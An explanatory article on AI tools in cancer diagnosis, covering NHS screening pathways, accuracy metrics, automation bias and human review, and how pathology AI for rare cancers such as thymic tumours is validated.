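# AI in hospital cancer diagnosis: accuracy, automation bias and the value of human review

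## How AI is used in cancer diagnosis and what human oversight means

Artificial intelligence (AI) in cancer diagnosis is software that searches medical images for signs of cancer. The images are usually mammograms (X-rays of the breast), chest X-rays, CT scans or scanned slides of tissue. Developers train most of these systems on many past images with known diagnoses. The software may score the whole image, mark a suspicious spot or draft part of the report. A clinician usually makes or approves the final diagnosis and is responsible for it.

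By June 2026, half of the hospital trusts in England's National Health Service (NHS) had AI for chest X-rays available, according to the UK government's *AI to speed up cancer diagnosis for millions of NHS patients*, which announced funding to extend it to every trust by 2029. The minister for digital government promised that this would happen "with clinicians firmly in control". That phrase could describe quite different arrangements, all of which nominally count as human oversight. A radiologist might study an image and form an opinion before looking at what the software found, or might glance at a finished result and click to approve it.

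### From mammogram to result letter

England's breast screening programme invites women every three years from the age of 50 up to their 71st birthday. A mammographer takes two images of each breast. The UK government's *Breast screening pathway requirements* call for double reading, in which two trained readers judge every set of images. A woman with no sign of cancer should get her result within two weeks. If the images look suspicious, the service recalls her to an assessment clinic for an examination, more imaging and, where necessary, a needle biopsy. Specialists from different disciplines meet to agree the outcome for every woman who has had a biopsy.

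A wrong flag on a mammogram leads to more tests, which usually reveal the mistake but cause worry and sometimes involve a needle biopsy. When a cancer is missed, no further tests follow. The woman receives a letter that clears her, and the disease may be found as an interval cancer, meaning one that doctors diagnose after a negative screen and before the next scheduled one.

When the two readers disagree, the case can go to arbitration, where a third reader or a small panel decides whether to recall the woman. Some services also arbitrate cases in which both readers want a recall, to bring down a high recall rate. *Breast screening*, the UK government's guidance for image readers, says that an arbitrator can reduce unnecessary recalls but cannot find cancers that the readers missed, since those cases normally never reach arbitration. Arbitration can still help detection indirectly, because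 readers can flag more cases when they know that someone will filter them.

Double reading is mandatory in England, but the second reader need not be blind to the first reader's opinion. The guidance cites evidence that blind reading finds more cancers but also produces more false alarms. According to the guidance, paperwork may reveal the first opinion even where a service has chosen blind reading, so keeping two opinions separate was already difficult before AI.

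### From biopsy to signed report

To turn a biopsy into an image, the laboratory fixes the tissue, embeds it, cuts it into sections and stains them, and a scanner converts each glass slide into a file that is typically one to two gigabytes (Wang and Odabachian, *Artificial intelligence in digital pathology*, 2026). The pathologist reads the slide on a screen, with or without AI analysis. The interpretation goes into the laboratory's information system and then into the patient's record.

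*Practical implementation of AI in a non‐academic, non‐commercial Pathology laboratory* (Deman, Broeckx and colleagues, 2025) describes in unusual detail where AI enters the workflow of a hospital laboratory in Antwerp. The laboratory sends scanned prostate biopsies to a commercial AI tool, which returns a heat map of suspicious areas and a partly completed structured report. The pathologist reviews the case, corrects the prefilled fields if necessary and validates the report. Validation transfers the report to the laboratory system, and the result can then go to the patient's record.

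In the year after the tool arrived, once staff had adapted to it, reports came out about nine hours faster and pathologists ordered roughly a quarter fewer extra stains per case. The study did not measure whether diagnoses became more accurate. Before going live, the laboratory had tested the tool on 20 past cases and found full agreement with the earlier diagnoses, a result statistically compatible with an error rate as high as 14%. Deman and colleagues defend the small number of cases partly by arguing that the pathologist can always see the unaltered slide and keeps final authority. They add that a tool with an active role in decisions would need stricter validation. The case for the software's safety therefore depends partly on human review, and 20 cases are weak evidence if that review corrects few errors.

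Breast screening also routinely uses a second reader, with arbitration if the two readers disagree, and the Antwerp account does not describe this safeguard. Findings about oversight in screening may therefore not apply well to rare cancers, which pathologists often diagnose from tissue.

### Four roles for the software

AI can be used in these pathways in four ways, and each gives the human a different chance to notice its mistakes. *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence* (Al-Bazzaz, Janicijevic and Strand, 2024) describes three of them for mammography.

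The software can be a concurrent aid, which displays its scores and marks while the clinician reads the case, as the Antwerp tool does. The clinician looks at every case, but usually with the AI's results in view.

AI can also replace one of the two people in double reading, acting as an independent second reader. EDITH, a British randomised trial that plans to include 660,000 women, is testing this in one of its arms. ISRCTN's *Artificial intelligence to help healthcare professionals detect cancer* (2025), the trial's public registry entry, specifies that a human reads first and the AI then looks for cancers the human may have missed. Humans settle disagreements by arbitration. The arbitrator therefore provides much of the oversight, and must decide whether a flag raised only by the AI is a real finding.

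EDITH's other experimental arm uses AI for triage, with the AI's score determining how many people read a case. One person reads the images if the AI rates the likelihood of cancer as low, and two read them if it is high. A very high score sends the case to arbitration whatever the readers think. These readers know the AI's classification before they decide, whereas the human in the second-reader arm gives an opinion before seeing it. NHS England's *First women join world-leading AI-assisted NHS breast screening trial* announced in November 2026 that recruitment had begun in Cambridge. It said a specialist would still see every scan, but for many women that will mean one specialist instead of two.

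The last possibility is that the software clears some cases without human review. Screening trials have begun to test this, but EDITH does not allow it. Where a service does allow it, a cancer that the software misses will stay hidden until symptoms or a later test reveal it.

### How to read the accuracy figures

All of these arrangements depend on how often the software misses cancers and how often it flags cancer where there is none. Suppose that 1,000 women attend screening and 10 of them have cancer. That is slightly above the real rate, since fewer than 1% of women who have a mammogram have the disease. The other numbers below are invented for illustration.

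| | Cancer | No cancer | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI flags the case | 8 | 50 | 58 |
| AI clears the case | 2 | 940 | 942 |
| Total | 10 | 990 | 1,000 |

Sensitivity is the share of people with cancer that the test flags, here 8 out of 10, or 80%. Specificity is the share of people without cancer that it clears, here 940 out of 990, or about 95%. The positive predictive value (PPV) is the share of flags that are correct, here only 8 out of 58, or 14%. It is low because women without cancer far outnumber those with it, so even a small error rate among them produces most of the flags. The negative predictive value (NPV) is the share of clearances that are correct, here 940 out of 942, or 99.8%.

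Predictive values depend on how common cancer is among the people tested. Al-Bazzaz and colleagues ran a commercial AI system on 758 mammograms, half of them from women with cancer. It had a sensitivity of 69%, a specificity of 96% and a positive predictive value (PPV) of 95%. With the same sensitivity and specificity, the PPV would be about 15% if 1% of the people tested had cancer, and below 2% if one in a thousand did.

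Most systems give each case a score, and someone has to choose the operating point, which is the threshold above which the system flags a case. A lower threshold catches more cancers but raises more false alarms. The mammogram study used a threshold of 40 on a scale from 0 to 100, which earlier work had chosen to match the specificity of an average screening radiologist. The AUC (area under the curve) describes a model across all possible thresholds. It is the probability that a randomly chosen cancer case scores higher than a randomly chosen case without cancer, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Readers cannot calculate the AUC from the table above, which shows only one operating point. A hospital also needs more than the AUC to work out how many cancers it will miss at its chosen threshold.

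Clinicians also have operating points, and these can shift. When radiologists first screened the women in the same study, they detected 61% of the cancers at a specificity of 98%. The study's own readers, working without AI, detected 81% at a specificity of 67%. Al-Bazzaz and colleagues think that the readers gradually sensed how many cancers were in the set and began to flag cases more readily. When the readers could see the AI's output, they detected 75% at a specificity of 86%, closer to the software's own figures. Only three radiologists took part, and they lacked the earlier images and patient histories that a clinic might provide, so the exact numbers may not apply elsewhere. But the result suggests that triage could also shift readers' operating points, because it deliberately changes the mix of cases they see.

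All these measures compare a test's results with a reference standard, the diagnosis assumed to be correct. The mammogram study used cancers recorded in a regional registry within two years of the screen. In pathology the standard is often the opinion of other pathologists, which is less reliable for rare tumours on which experts disagree.

### Automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to follow automated advice over one's own judgement or contrary evidence. A clinician makes an error of commission by accepting a wrong output, for instance by recalling a woman because the software marked a harmless shadow. An error of omission is missing something because the software did not flag it.

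The psychologists Kathleen Mosier and Linda Skitka introduced the concept of automation bias, which originated in aviation, according to *Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026). Crashes had continued despite automated flight systems. *Black Box Warning*, a paper on language models in infectious-disease medicine, quotes Skitka and colleagues' explanation that people who have automated cues seem less inclined to look for other information or to think hard about what they have.

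Researchers need to separate automation bias from ordinary mistakes. A cancer that the software misses may be so faint that the radiologist would have missed it anyway. Rosbach and colleagues had 28 pathology experts estimate the percentage of tumour cells in images, first alone and then, two weeks later, with AI advice. They counted the cases in which a correct first estimate became wrong after wrong advice, about 7% by their measure. This method isolates the influence of the advice, but it only works for people who have already given an answer. *Automation bias in electronic prescribing* instead compares people who have a faulty aid with people who have none, which also reveals errors of omission.

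### When review is symbolic

Whether anyone corrects an error matters more to a patient than what caused it. Two rates measure the results of human review. The catch rate is the share of the AI's wrong outputs for which the clinician's final decision is right. The wrongful override rate is the share of the AI's right outputs for which the clinician's final decision is wrong.

In the table above, the AI is wrong 52 times and right 948 times. A radiologist reviewing all 1,000 cases might reject 30 of the 50 false alarms, find neither of the missed cancers and mistakenly dismiss one of the eight correct flags. The catch rate would then be 30 out of 52, or 58%, and the wrongful override rate about 0.1%. Total errors would fall from 52 to 23, but three women would go home with an undetected cancer, compared with two if the AI had worked alone. A catch rate that combines missed cancers and false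 alarms can hide this, so it is worth asking for separate rates.

How often the clinician agrees with the AI is a much poorer guide, because the rate can be the same for good and bad reviewers. A perfect reviewer of these 1,000 cases would overrule the software 52 times, but so would a reviewer who accepted all of its mistakes and reversed 52 of its correct outputs.

Review is symbolic when a rule requires it but its catch rate is close to zero, so nearly all of the AI's errors still reach the patient. There is no obvious cut-off for how low the rate must be, and a service might reasonably accept a low rate for false alarms, which the assessment clinic will sort out, but not for missed cancers. Review can also fail because the clinician overrules the AI too often. This kind of review is not symbolic, since it changes many results, but it may leave patients worse off than the software alone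 would have.

How the reviewer works presumably affects both rates. A reviewer may form an independent opinion by examining the image without starting from the AI's output, or may check that the output looks plausible and sign it, taking on responsibility and any legal duties that come with the signature. The Antwerp software permits either approach, and the validated report could look the same. The US FDA's *De Novo Summary (DEN200080)* describes another prostate tool, which points to a suspicious location only after the pathologist's initial review. That order makes room for an independent opinion but cannot ensure that the first look is careful, and an independent opinion from a weak reader may simply produce more wrongful overrides.

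Kettering General Hospital in England shows how hard it is for outsiders to judge human review of AI results. In late November 2026 NDTV reported that AI software there analyses scans for signs of lung cancer before the radiology team decides whether a patient needs further investigation. Sakshi's *క్యాన్సర్ను ముందే పసిగడుతున్న ఏఐ!*, a Telugu newspaper report, puts the number of chest X-rays analysed since November 2024 at 62,661 and says that clinicians must view every one and make the final decision. A consultant radiographer at the hospital said that patients can sometimes have their X-ray and a follow-up CT scan reported before they leave. Same-visit reporting may matter more than moving urgent X-rays to the front of the queue, because a randomised trial across five NHS trusts, which UCLH (2026) helped to lead, found that such reordering did not by itself lead to earlier lung cancer diagnoses.

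The radiographer also said that AI makes clinicians more confident in their final judgement. Confidence is a doubtful sign of good review. In the experiment by Rosbach and colleagues, experts who felt surer of their AI-assisted answers also tended to rely more on the AI. To learn its catch rate, the hospital would have to record what clinicians decided about each output and follow up both the patients whose X-rays the software had flagged and those whose X-rays it had cleared.

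## How AI for rare cancers is validated

The US National Cancer Institute sets the threshold for a rare cancer at 15 new cases per 100,000 people a year, while Lems, Moonemans and colleagues (2026) set it at 6 in *DALPHIN*, a benchmark built from cases in six countries. Together, rare cancers make up 20 to 25% of all cancers and more than 70% of those in children, according to He, Zhou and colleagues (2025) in *Boosting Pathology Foundation Models via Few-shot Prompt-tuning for Rare Cancer Subtyping*.

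Both limits cover a wide range of diseases. Tumours of the thymus, a small gland in the upper chest, affect only two or three people per million in the United States each year, according to UChicago Medicine's *AI tool helps diagnose an often-misclassified group of rare thymic tumors*. That rate is at most a fiftieth of the American limit. The World Health Organization (WHO) divides these tumours into six subtypes, and a hospital serving a million people might see two or three cases a year of all six combined. Salivary gland cancers in Germany are about twice as common as thymic tumours in the United States but more varied, with 21 malignant types on the WHO's list, according to Roesel, Kiermeyer and colleagues (2026) in *Pathology foundation models for training-free case retrieval in salivary gland tumors*.

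Conventional image classifiers need large numbers of examples. *PRET is a few-shot system for pan-cancer recognition without example training* (Li, Ning and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier project that used nearly 45,000 slides to train models for prostate cancer, skin cancer and lymph node metastases. One catalogue lists nearly 900 tumour types, and for most of them no hospital could collect that many slides. Even in lung cancer, the most common cancer worldwide, developers struggle to build datasets for rare subtypes, according to *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026). That paper describes PulmoFoundation, a model that pathologists have tested in a trial.

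### How a pathology foundation model works

A pathology foundation model gets around part of this shortage by learning what tissue looks like before it is trained on any diagnoses. Virchow, which the company Paige built with Microsoft Research and Memorial Sloan Kettering Cancer Center in New York, is a well-documented example. Vorontsov, Bozkurt and colleagues (2024) describe how they trained it in *A foundation model for clinical-grade computational pathology and rare cancers detection*.

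A scanned slide is too large for the network to process whole, so the software finds the areas that contain tissue and cuts them into square tiles. Virchow's tiles are about a tenth of a millimetre across. The developers had about 13 billion tiles from roughly 1.5 million slides and trained the model on 2 billion chosen at random.

The training is self-supervised, so it needs no labels. It uses two copies of a neural network, a student and a teacher. Both receive versions of the same tile, but the student's version is altered or partly hidden. Training adjusts the student until its numerical description of the tile matches the teacher's. The teacher is a slowly changing average of earlier versions of the student. To match the teacher's description when parts of the tile are missing, the student must learn regularities in tissue, such as the shapes of nuclei or the arrangement of glands. The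 finished model turns each tile into an embedding, a list of 2,560 numbers, and tiles that look alike get similar lists.

A second, smaller model called an aggregator then combines the tiles into one answer for the slide or specimen. In a common design, it gives each tile *i* a weight *a*ᵢ, with all the weights adding up to 1, and computes a weighted average of the embeddings:

*z* = *a*₁*h*₁ + *a*₂*h*₂ + … + *a*ₙ*h*ₙ

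Here *h*ᵢ is the embedding of tile *i*, and a final layer converts *z* into a score. A tumour may occupy a tiny part of the slide, but a few cancerous tiles can still dominate the average if their weights are large enough. The aggregator needs only one diagnosis per specimen, which developers can take from old pathology reports. Vorontsov and colleagues used about 40,000 labelled specimens at this stage, but there may be only ten for a rare tumour.

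### Adapting a model with few labelled cases

In few-shot tuning, developers leave the large tile model as it is and train only a small part on top, using a few labelled slides ("shots") of each tumour type. Zero-shot diagnosis uses none. It relies on models that have learned from images paired with text, so that a picture of a tumour and a description of it get similar embeddings. The software embeds a phrase such as "an image showing ganglioglioma" for every candidate diagnosis and chooses the phrase closest to the tile:

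diagnosis = the *i* that maximises cos(*v*, *t*ᵢ)

where *v* is the tile's embedding, *t*ᵢ is that of phrase *i*, and cos is the cosine similarity, which is 1 when two embeddings point in the same direction. A vote across the tiles can then give the diagnosis for the slide. This works only if the model met enough images and text about the disease in training, which is least likely for the rarest tumours.

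PathPT, developed by He and colleagues, uses zero-shot matching to get many labelled tiles from each labelled slide. Given a slide labelled as subtype A, the software first classifies its tiles by zero-shot matching, then trains only on those classified as normal or A. It also replaces the hand-written phrases with numerical prompts that it adjusts during training. But if the initial matching is poor, the tile labels will be too. On brain tumours, PathPT did worse than ordinary aggregators when He and colleagues built it on three weaker image-text models.

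In retrieval, the pathologist marks a region of the slide, and the software searches the hospital's archive for tissue with similar embeddings instead of classifying the region itself. It returns a ranked list of past cases with their diagnoses. Roesel and colleagues tested this in Munich on 137 salivary gland tumours of 12 types, removing each case in turn and searching the remaining cases for matches. Removing whole cases was important because each patient had contributed about seven slides, and the search could otherwise have returned another slide of the same tumour.

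### Results from Virchow to the thymic classifier

Vorontsov and colleagues tested Virchow in 2024 on 6,142 specimens covering nine common and seven rare cancers. The AUC was 0.950 overall and 0.937 for the 2,595 specimens in the rare group. Half of all the specimens came from outside the hospital that supplied the training slides. The AUC was lower for cancers of the cervix (0.875) and bone (0.841). When the threshold was set to catch 95% of cancers, the detector wrongly flagged 27.5% of the specimens without cancer (a specificity of 72.5%).

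These results are impressive for a single detector, but they are weaker evidence about rare cancers than the headline suggests. Vorontsov and colleagues used the American definition of a rare cancer and sorted cancers by organ, so their rare group includes stomach, liver and ovarian cancer. The detector also detected only whether cancer was present, and with a rare tumour it is often harder to identify the type.

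Later that year, *Multimodal Whole Slide Foundation Model for Pathology* (Ding, Wagner and colleagues, 2024) introduced TITAN, which extended self-supervised training from single tiles to large regions and whole slides. This left less for an aggregator to learn from a few cases. The developers used 335,645 slides, about 183,000 pathology reports and 423,122 captions written by another AI system. In retrieval tests across 43 rare cancer types, TITAN outperformed earlier slide models. This comparison does not establish that TITAN is accurate enough for clinical use, and errors in the AI-written captions could have passed into the model.

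In 2025, He and colleagues assembled eight datasets, with 56 subtypes and about 2,900 slides, to test how well PathPT could name rare tumours. They measured balanced accuracy, which is the average of the sensitivities for each subtype, so a subtype with five test slides counts as much as one with a hundred. On 30 types of brain tumour, guessing would give about 0.03, and the best zero-shot model reached 0.408. PathPT raised this to 0.679 with ten training slides per type, but still got about a third of cases wrong on average. On childhood cancers, the best result of any method was 0.551.

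Results from 2026 look stronger for common cancers. Li and colleagues built PRET, a system that needs no extra training and compares each tile of a slide with marked tiles from one to eight example slides. In tests with 4,484 slides, it reached an AUC above 0.97 on 15 of 23 benchmarks. With eight examples, its AUC for detecting lymph node metastases was 0.987, compared with an average of 0.810 for 11 pathologists. But most of the benchmarks involve common cancers, and PRET's AUC was lower, at 0.856, when it distinguished types of lymphoma from four examples of each.

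In Munich, the best model ranked a case of the correct type first in 62.5% of searches and among the top five in 81.3%, averaged across the 12 types. For these searches, a pathologist chose the region to search. When software chose it, the same model ranked the correct type first about 54% of the time. The pathologist may therefore have improved the result before the AI produced anything to review.

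Lems and colleagues compared 31 pathologists with GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and PathChat+, a specialised pathology assistant, on cases that covered 130 diagnoses. None of the AI systems reached expert level on rare cancers, although PathChat+ came close. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro both have newer successors. The scores measured how closely the wording of each answer matched the reference diagnosis, so they are only a rough guide to whether an answer would have harmed a patient.

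The thymic tumour classifier has the narrower purpose of identifying a tumour's subtype. Its accuracy matters for treatment because thymic carcinoma is more aggressive than the other subtypes, called thymomas, and doctors treat it differently. Garassino and Pietroluongo explain in *AI and the Diagnosis of TETs* that their group trained the classifier on slides from a public archive, The Cancer Genome Atlas, and tested it on 112 consecutive cases from the University of Chicago. It named the correct subtype in 77.7% of cases and the correct treatment group in 91.1%, and it identified every carcinoma. Accuracy was similar on surgical specimens and small biopsies, according to The Pathologist's *AI Tool Improves Rare Thymic Cancer Diagnosis* (2026).

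The percentages imply that the model assigned the wrong subtype to about 25 of the 112 tumours, 10 of which it also put in the wrong treatment group. The journal paper, *Deep Learning Discriminates Thymic Epithelial Tumors Histological Subtypes Using Digital Pathology*, reports an accuracy of 94.6% for separating carcinoma from everything else, or six errors. The model missed no carcinomas, so all six must have been thymomas it labelled as carcinoma. A reviewer who accepted every output would have exposed those six patients to the wrong treatment.

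Garassino has described the classifier as a tool that identifies 100% of thymic carcinomas "in the hands of a non-expert pathologist". The published figures are for the model alone. A non-expert using it might correct some of the six false alarms, or might reject a correct carcinoma diagnosis.

### What a perfect score on 20 cases is worth

How reassuring the 100% sensitivity is depends on how many of the 112 tumours were carcinomas. Suppose there were 20. If the model's true miss rate is *p*, and the cases are independent, the chance that it misses none of the 20 is (1 − *p*)²⁰. The highest miss rate that would still produce a perfect score at least 5% of the time is the solution of

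(1 − *p*)²⁰ = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/20) ≈ 0.14

A perfect score on 20 cases is therefore still compatible, at 95% confidence, with a true miss rate of up to about 14%. The Antwerp laboratory's 20 test cases gave the same figure. This limit is one-sided, and the usual two-sided interval would extend to about 17%. When no cancers are missed, dividing 3 by the number of cases gives a good approximation of the one-sided limit.

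| Cancers tested, with none missed | Highest miss rate still compatible with the result |
|---|---|
| 5 | 45% |
| 20 | 14% |
| 60 | 5% |
| 300 | 1% |

The top row is realistic for rare subtypes. The PathPT study by He and colleagues had only ten slides of one liver cancer, macrotrabecular hepatoblastoma, and divided them about equally between training and testing. Most rare cancers have far too few cases for the bottom row. At the American rate, a country of 60 million people would have 120 to 180 thymic tumours of all kinds a year, so collecting 300 thymic carcinomas would take years even if every hospital took part.

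Under the same assumption of 20 carcinomas, and with six false alarms, the model would have labelled 26 tumours as carcinoma and been right about 20, a positive predictive value of 77%. This value would be lower in a hospital where carcinomas made up a smaller share of cases.

Published confidence intervals can make small studies look more precise than they are. In *A Novel Deep Learning Model for Automated Classification of Thymic Epithelial Tumors*, Sharma, Sacco and colleagues tested a related model from the Chicago group. They split 119 slides into three parts, trained on two and tested on the third, then rotated the parts so that each was used for testing. The model identified the correct subtype 59.4% of the time, with a stated 95% interval of 55.3 to 63.5%. A simple binomial calculation for 119 slides gives a wider interval, about 51 to 68%. The published interval probably reflects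 variation between training rounds and leaves out much of the uncertainty about which patients happened to be in the archive.

Sacco, Pietroluongo and colleagues had already tested an earlier thymic model on 88 slides from the same hospital, the University of Chicago, with only moderate success. They reported that test in a 2024 conference abstract with the same title as the journal paper. If some of those patients are also among the 112 in the final test, that test was not entirely new to the developers, because they had already seen how one of their models performed on those patients' slides.

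### When experts disagree about the answer

All of these calculations assume that the reference diagnosis is correct. According to Garassino and Pietroluongo, a second expert opinion changes the classification of thymic tumours in up to 57% of cases. Sharma and colleagues put the figure at up to 56% and report that review changed the patient's management in 40% of cases. Disagreement is greatest between neighbouring subtypes, such as B1 and B2 thymoma, which differ in their proportions of epithelial cells and lymphocytes.

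A panel of expert pathologists made the diagnoses in the training archive, but a single expert confirmed those in the Chicago test. The 77.7% figure therefore measures the model's agreement with one person, whose judgements might differ from the panel's. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was 0.716 for the six subtypes and 0.859 for the three treatment groups.

To interpret these numbers, a hospital would need to know how often two thymic experts agree on the same slides. If they agreed 80% of the time, a model at 77.7% would agree with the reference expert nearly as often as a colleague would. A model at 95% might have learned that expert's habits. *DALPHIN* reports this kind of comparison for a simpler question. Subspecialty experts who classified growths as benign, uncertain, in situ or malignant had a kappa of only about 0.8 against the reference.

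*What Does It Mean for a Medical AI System to Be Right?* (Gitau, 2026) discusses the same problem in bone marrow samples, where haematologists disagree about which cells count as plasma cells. A majority vote among experts produces a single label but hides that the case was borderline. Gitau suggests keeping the disagreement in the data by recording how likely each diagnosis is for each image. Gitau also suggests that developers report how well the experts agreed whenever they report accuracy. These proposals are untested, but reporting agreement would take little effort and would make small studies much easier to judge.

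### Tumours missing from the list, and slides from elsewhere

A standard classifier divides its probability among the diagnoses on its list, so it will name one of them even if the patient has something else. The thymic model cannot recognise micronodular thymoma or mixed tumours, because its training data contained none. It would still label a slide of one of these as type A, B2 or another subtype from its training data, perhaps with a high score.

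Most benchmarks don't reveal this weakness, because their designers need enough cases of each cancer to test. The study by He and colleagues included only brain tumour types with at least 30 slides. Roesel and colleagues excluded any type with a single case, so the archive held a correct match for every search. Both choices are reasonable, but they exclude the tumours that would cause the most trouble in practice.

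Models may detect rare cancers more reliably than they identify the type. In Virchow's tests, the general cancer detector picked up lymphomas in prostate and lymph node tissue even though its developers had not trained it on cancers of that kind. An unfamiliar tumour can still look abnormal, so a hospital could reasonably trust a model to flag tissue as suspicious without trusting its diagnosis of the cancer type.

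Models can also learn to recognise which hospital a slide came from instead of the disease. Laboratories stain tissue slightly differently, and scanners reproduce colours differently. If nearly all the training slides of a rare tumour came from one specialist centre, a model could score well by recognising the colours typical of that centre's slides. Training on thousands of cases from many hospitals would tend to correct this, but a set of ten slides may include no case where the shortcut fails.

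The evidence that these tools work across hospitals is mixed. PRET's AUC for lymph node metastases was 0.987 on the original test set, 0.953 on deliberately degraded scans and 0.894 on a separate test across hospitals. The best rival method scored only 0.716 on that last test, but a hospital relying on PRET's first figure would have overestimated its accuracy. He and colleagues trained and tested PathPT on childhood cancer slides from a single Shanghai hospital, so those results cannot show whether it works elsewhere. The Munich archive's slides likewise came from one department and were scanned with one model of scanner.

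Larger and more varied training sets should help. Virchow's training slides all came from Memorial Sloan Kettering, while its successor, Virchow2, used 3.1 million slides from 225,401 patients at institutions around the world, according to the review *Artificial intelligence in digital pathology diagnosis and analysis*. But the small set of labelled slides used to adapt the model can reintroduce the shortcut. UChicago Medicine reports that differences in slide preparation and scanning are the main challenge in extending the thymic classifier to other hospitals.

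### Warnings, abstention and molecular tests

One response to unfamiliar tumours is anomaly detection, in which software measures how much a slide differs from the closest match in its reference data and warns the pathologist if the difference is large. The similarity scores in the Munich study give a rough idea of how well this might work. For the best model, a correct match scored higher than an incorrect one about 75% of the time (AUC 0.754). That is useful for ranking cases but too weak for an alarm a pathologist could rely on. The study also did not test tumours with no counterpart in the archive, which are the ones that matter most here.

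A model can also abstain when it is uncertain and leave the case to an expert. Gitau gives the example of a model that assigns a cell a 52% chance of being a plasma cell and a 48% chance of being something else. Reporting only "plasma cell" hides this uncertainty. Abstention depends on calibration, meaning that predictions made with 70% confidence should be right about 70% of the time. Neural networks tend to be overconfident, and checking their calibration takes many cases at each level of confidence, which are hard to collect for a rare tumour. Developers should also report how often the model abstains, because it could achieve excellent accuracy by answering only the easy cases.

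Pooled international test sets address the shortage of cases more directly. Lems and colleagues made their images public but kept the answers hidden on a separate platform, which scores submissions. This prevents developers from training on the answers, which is a risk with public archives. Because one model had already trained on the archive that supplied the test slides, He and colleagues had to leave it out of several comparisons. The pool from Lems and colleagues is biased, however, because contributors chose only cases they could diagnose from routinely stained slides. For thymic tumours, BiotechHunter's *Artificial Intelligence Prediction Tool in Thymic Epithelial Tumors* lists an observational study that is recruiting 1,020 participants and should finish in August 2027. The study would have nine times as many patients as in Chicago, which would narrow the uncertainty considerably,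 and new patients are a harder test than stored slides.

Molecular testing offers evidence that does not depend on how the tissue looks. Roesel and colleagues note that pathologists cannot reliably separate some salivary tumours by appearance alone, and that researchers keep defining new types from molecular findings. No amount of training on images will fully solve that problem, but an image model may help a pathologist decide which test to order.

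The best-known AI tool for rare cancers in clinical use is a brain tumour classifier developed in Heidelberg. It uses the pattern of methyl groups, small chemical tags on DNA, which differs between tumour types. The classifier compares a patient's pattern with those of reference tumours and gives a score for the closest class. If no class scores highly enough, it abstains and reports "no match". Specialist centres use it alongside microscopy, and the WHO includes methylation patterns in its diagnostic criteria for some brain tumours. The classifier depends on a list of known classes, and a sample with few tumour cells can give an unclear result. But its errors have different causes from those of a pathologist or an image model, so its agreement with either is stronger evidence for a diagnosis than agreement between two readers of the same slide.

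### What a reviewer can check

Many pathologists see only a handful of thymic tumours in their careers, and Garassino and Pietroluongo warn that a patient in a community hospital may get a diagnosis from someone who has never seen one. That reviewer has no past cases to judge the AI's answer against.

General training still helps pathologists judge whether cancer is present. A pathologist who examined Virchow's failures found that 45% of the missed cancers were in specimens with only small areas of tumour. Another 26%, or 11 cases, contained more than minimal cancer, and there was no obvious reason for the miss. A pathologist who searched the slide without relying on the AI might well have found those. Of the false alarms, 53% were precancerous changes and 17% were artefacts such as crushed cells, folded tissue or blurred areas, which a generalist can often recognise.

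Naming the tumour is harder to check. The thymic classifier produces a heat map of the regions that most influenced its answer. The map can show that the classifier relied on the wrong area, such as a fold or normal tissue. But an inexperienced reviewer cannot use it to determine whether the highlighted cells belong to a B2 or a B3 thymoma. Gitau points out that knowing which regions influenced a model's answer is different from knowing how far to trust the model.

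The Munich system retrieves similar cases with confirmed diagnoses, and the pathologist can open each slide to compare the tissue in its original place. This partly makes up for the pathologist never having seen the disease. But in nearly a fifth of searches, averaged across cancer types, none of the top five cases was of the correct type. A reviewer who then picks the closest match may feel more certain than one who had no matches at all.

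The reviewer can also check whether the model's list includes the diagnoses that fit the patient's age, symptoms and scans, and whether anyone has tested the model on slides from the same laboratory. After that, the most useful step is often to order a molecular test or send the slide to a reference centre. If neither is available, a pathologist who has never seen that type of tumour has little basis for overruling the software's diagnosis, and signing the report adds little protection against a wrong one.

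## What accuracy figures show and what they leave out

A pathologist who cannot check the software's diagnosis has to rely on its published accuracy, as does the hospital that buys the software. How far they can trust that figure depends largely on which patients the study included, how common cancer was among them and how long researchers followed them.

### The ladder of evidence

Developers usually test a model first on an internal test set, a group of cases they set aside before training. Good results show that the model has done more than memorize the training cases. But the test slides come from the same hospital, laboratory and scanners as the training slides, so a model that relies on a shortcut specific to that hospital can still do well. An external test uses cases from hospitals that supplied no training data, where such shortcuts are more likely to fail.

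Both kinds of test normally use stored cases, and researchers often add extra cancers to have enough to analyze. The results may not hold in a clinic, where nearly everyone is healthy. *External validation of a commercial artificial intelligence algorithm on a diverse population* (2025), a study from the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA), noted that there was little data on AI reading ordinary screening mammograms without such additions.

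The next step is a prospective study, in which researchers freeze the software and then run it on every eligible patient who arrives. In many of these studies, clinicians never see the output, so it cannot affect care. *From image biomarkers to treatment decisions*, a review of AI in gynaecological cancer, points out that live data include blurred scans and scans with badly timed contrast injections, which developers typically remove from their training sets.

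The strongest evidence comes from studies of whether patients live longer or suffer less serious illness. These studies need a comparison group whose clinicians worked without the AI, preferably chosen at random, as in Sweden's MASAI screening trial. Accuracy alone doesn't show whether patients benefit. In a British trial, for example, using AI to change the order in which chest X-rays were read did not lead to earlier diagnoses.

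### How PulmoFoundation's results changed

PulmoFoundation is a version of Virchow2 further trained on about 40,000 lung slides. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* reports the model's AUC on the first three steps of the ladder. The prospective study covered 1,357 consecutive patients at Nanfang Hospital in Guangzhou between October 2024 and November 2025. The model made its predictions before the pathologists reached their final diagnoses, and the developers did not retrain it during the study.

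| Task | Internal | External | Prospective |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benign or malignant, biopsy | 0.970 | 0.916 | 0.992 |
| Benign or malignant, frozen section during surgery | 0.986 | 0.999 and 0.970 | 0.970 |
| Adenocarcinoma or squamous cell carcinoma | 0.955 | 0.997 and 0.977 | 0.993 |
| Spread to lymph nodes | 0.975 | none | 0.849 |

The model did better on biopsies in the prospective study than in either earlier test. With only 250 biopsies, the improvement over the internal test could be chance. The gap between the prospective result of 0.992 and the external result of 0.916 is probably due more to location than to chance. The prospective study took place at Nanfang, where the developers had also trained the parts of the model that make each diagnosis, so it tested the model on new patients but in the same laboratory. A hospital elsewhere would do better to base its plans on the external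 figure.

The model uses only a slide of the lung tumour to predict whether the cancer has spread to the lymph nodes. It wrongly predicted spread in 95 of the 300 patients without it, a specificity of 68%, and missed 8 of the 86 patients whose cancer had spread. Fewer than half of its positive predictions were correct.

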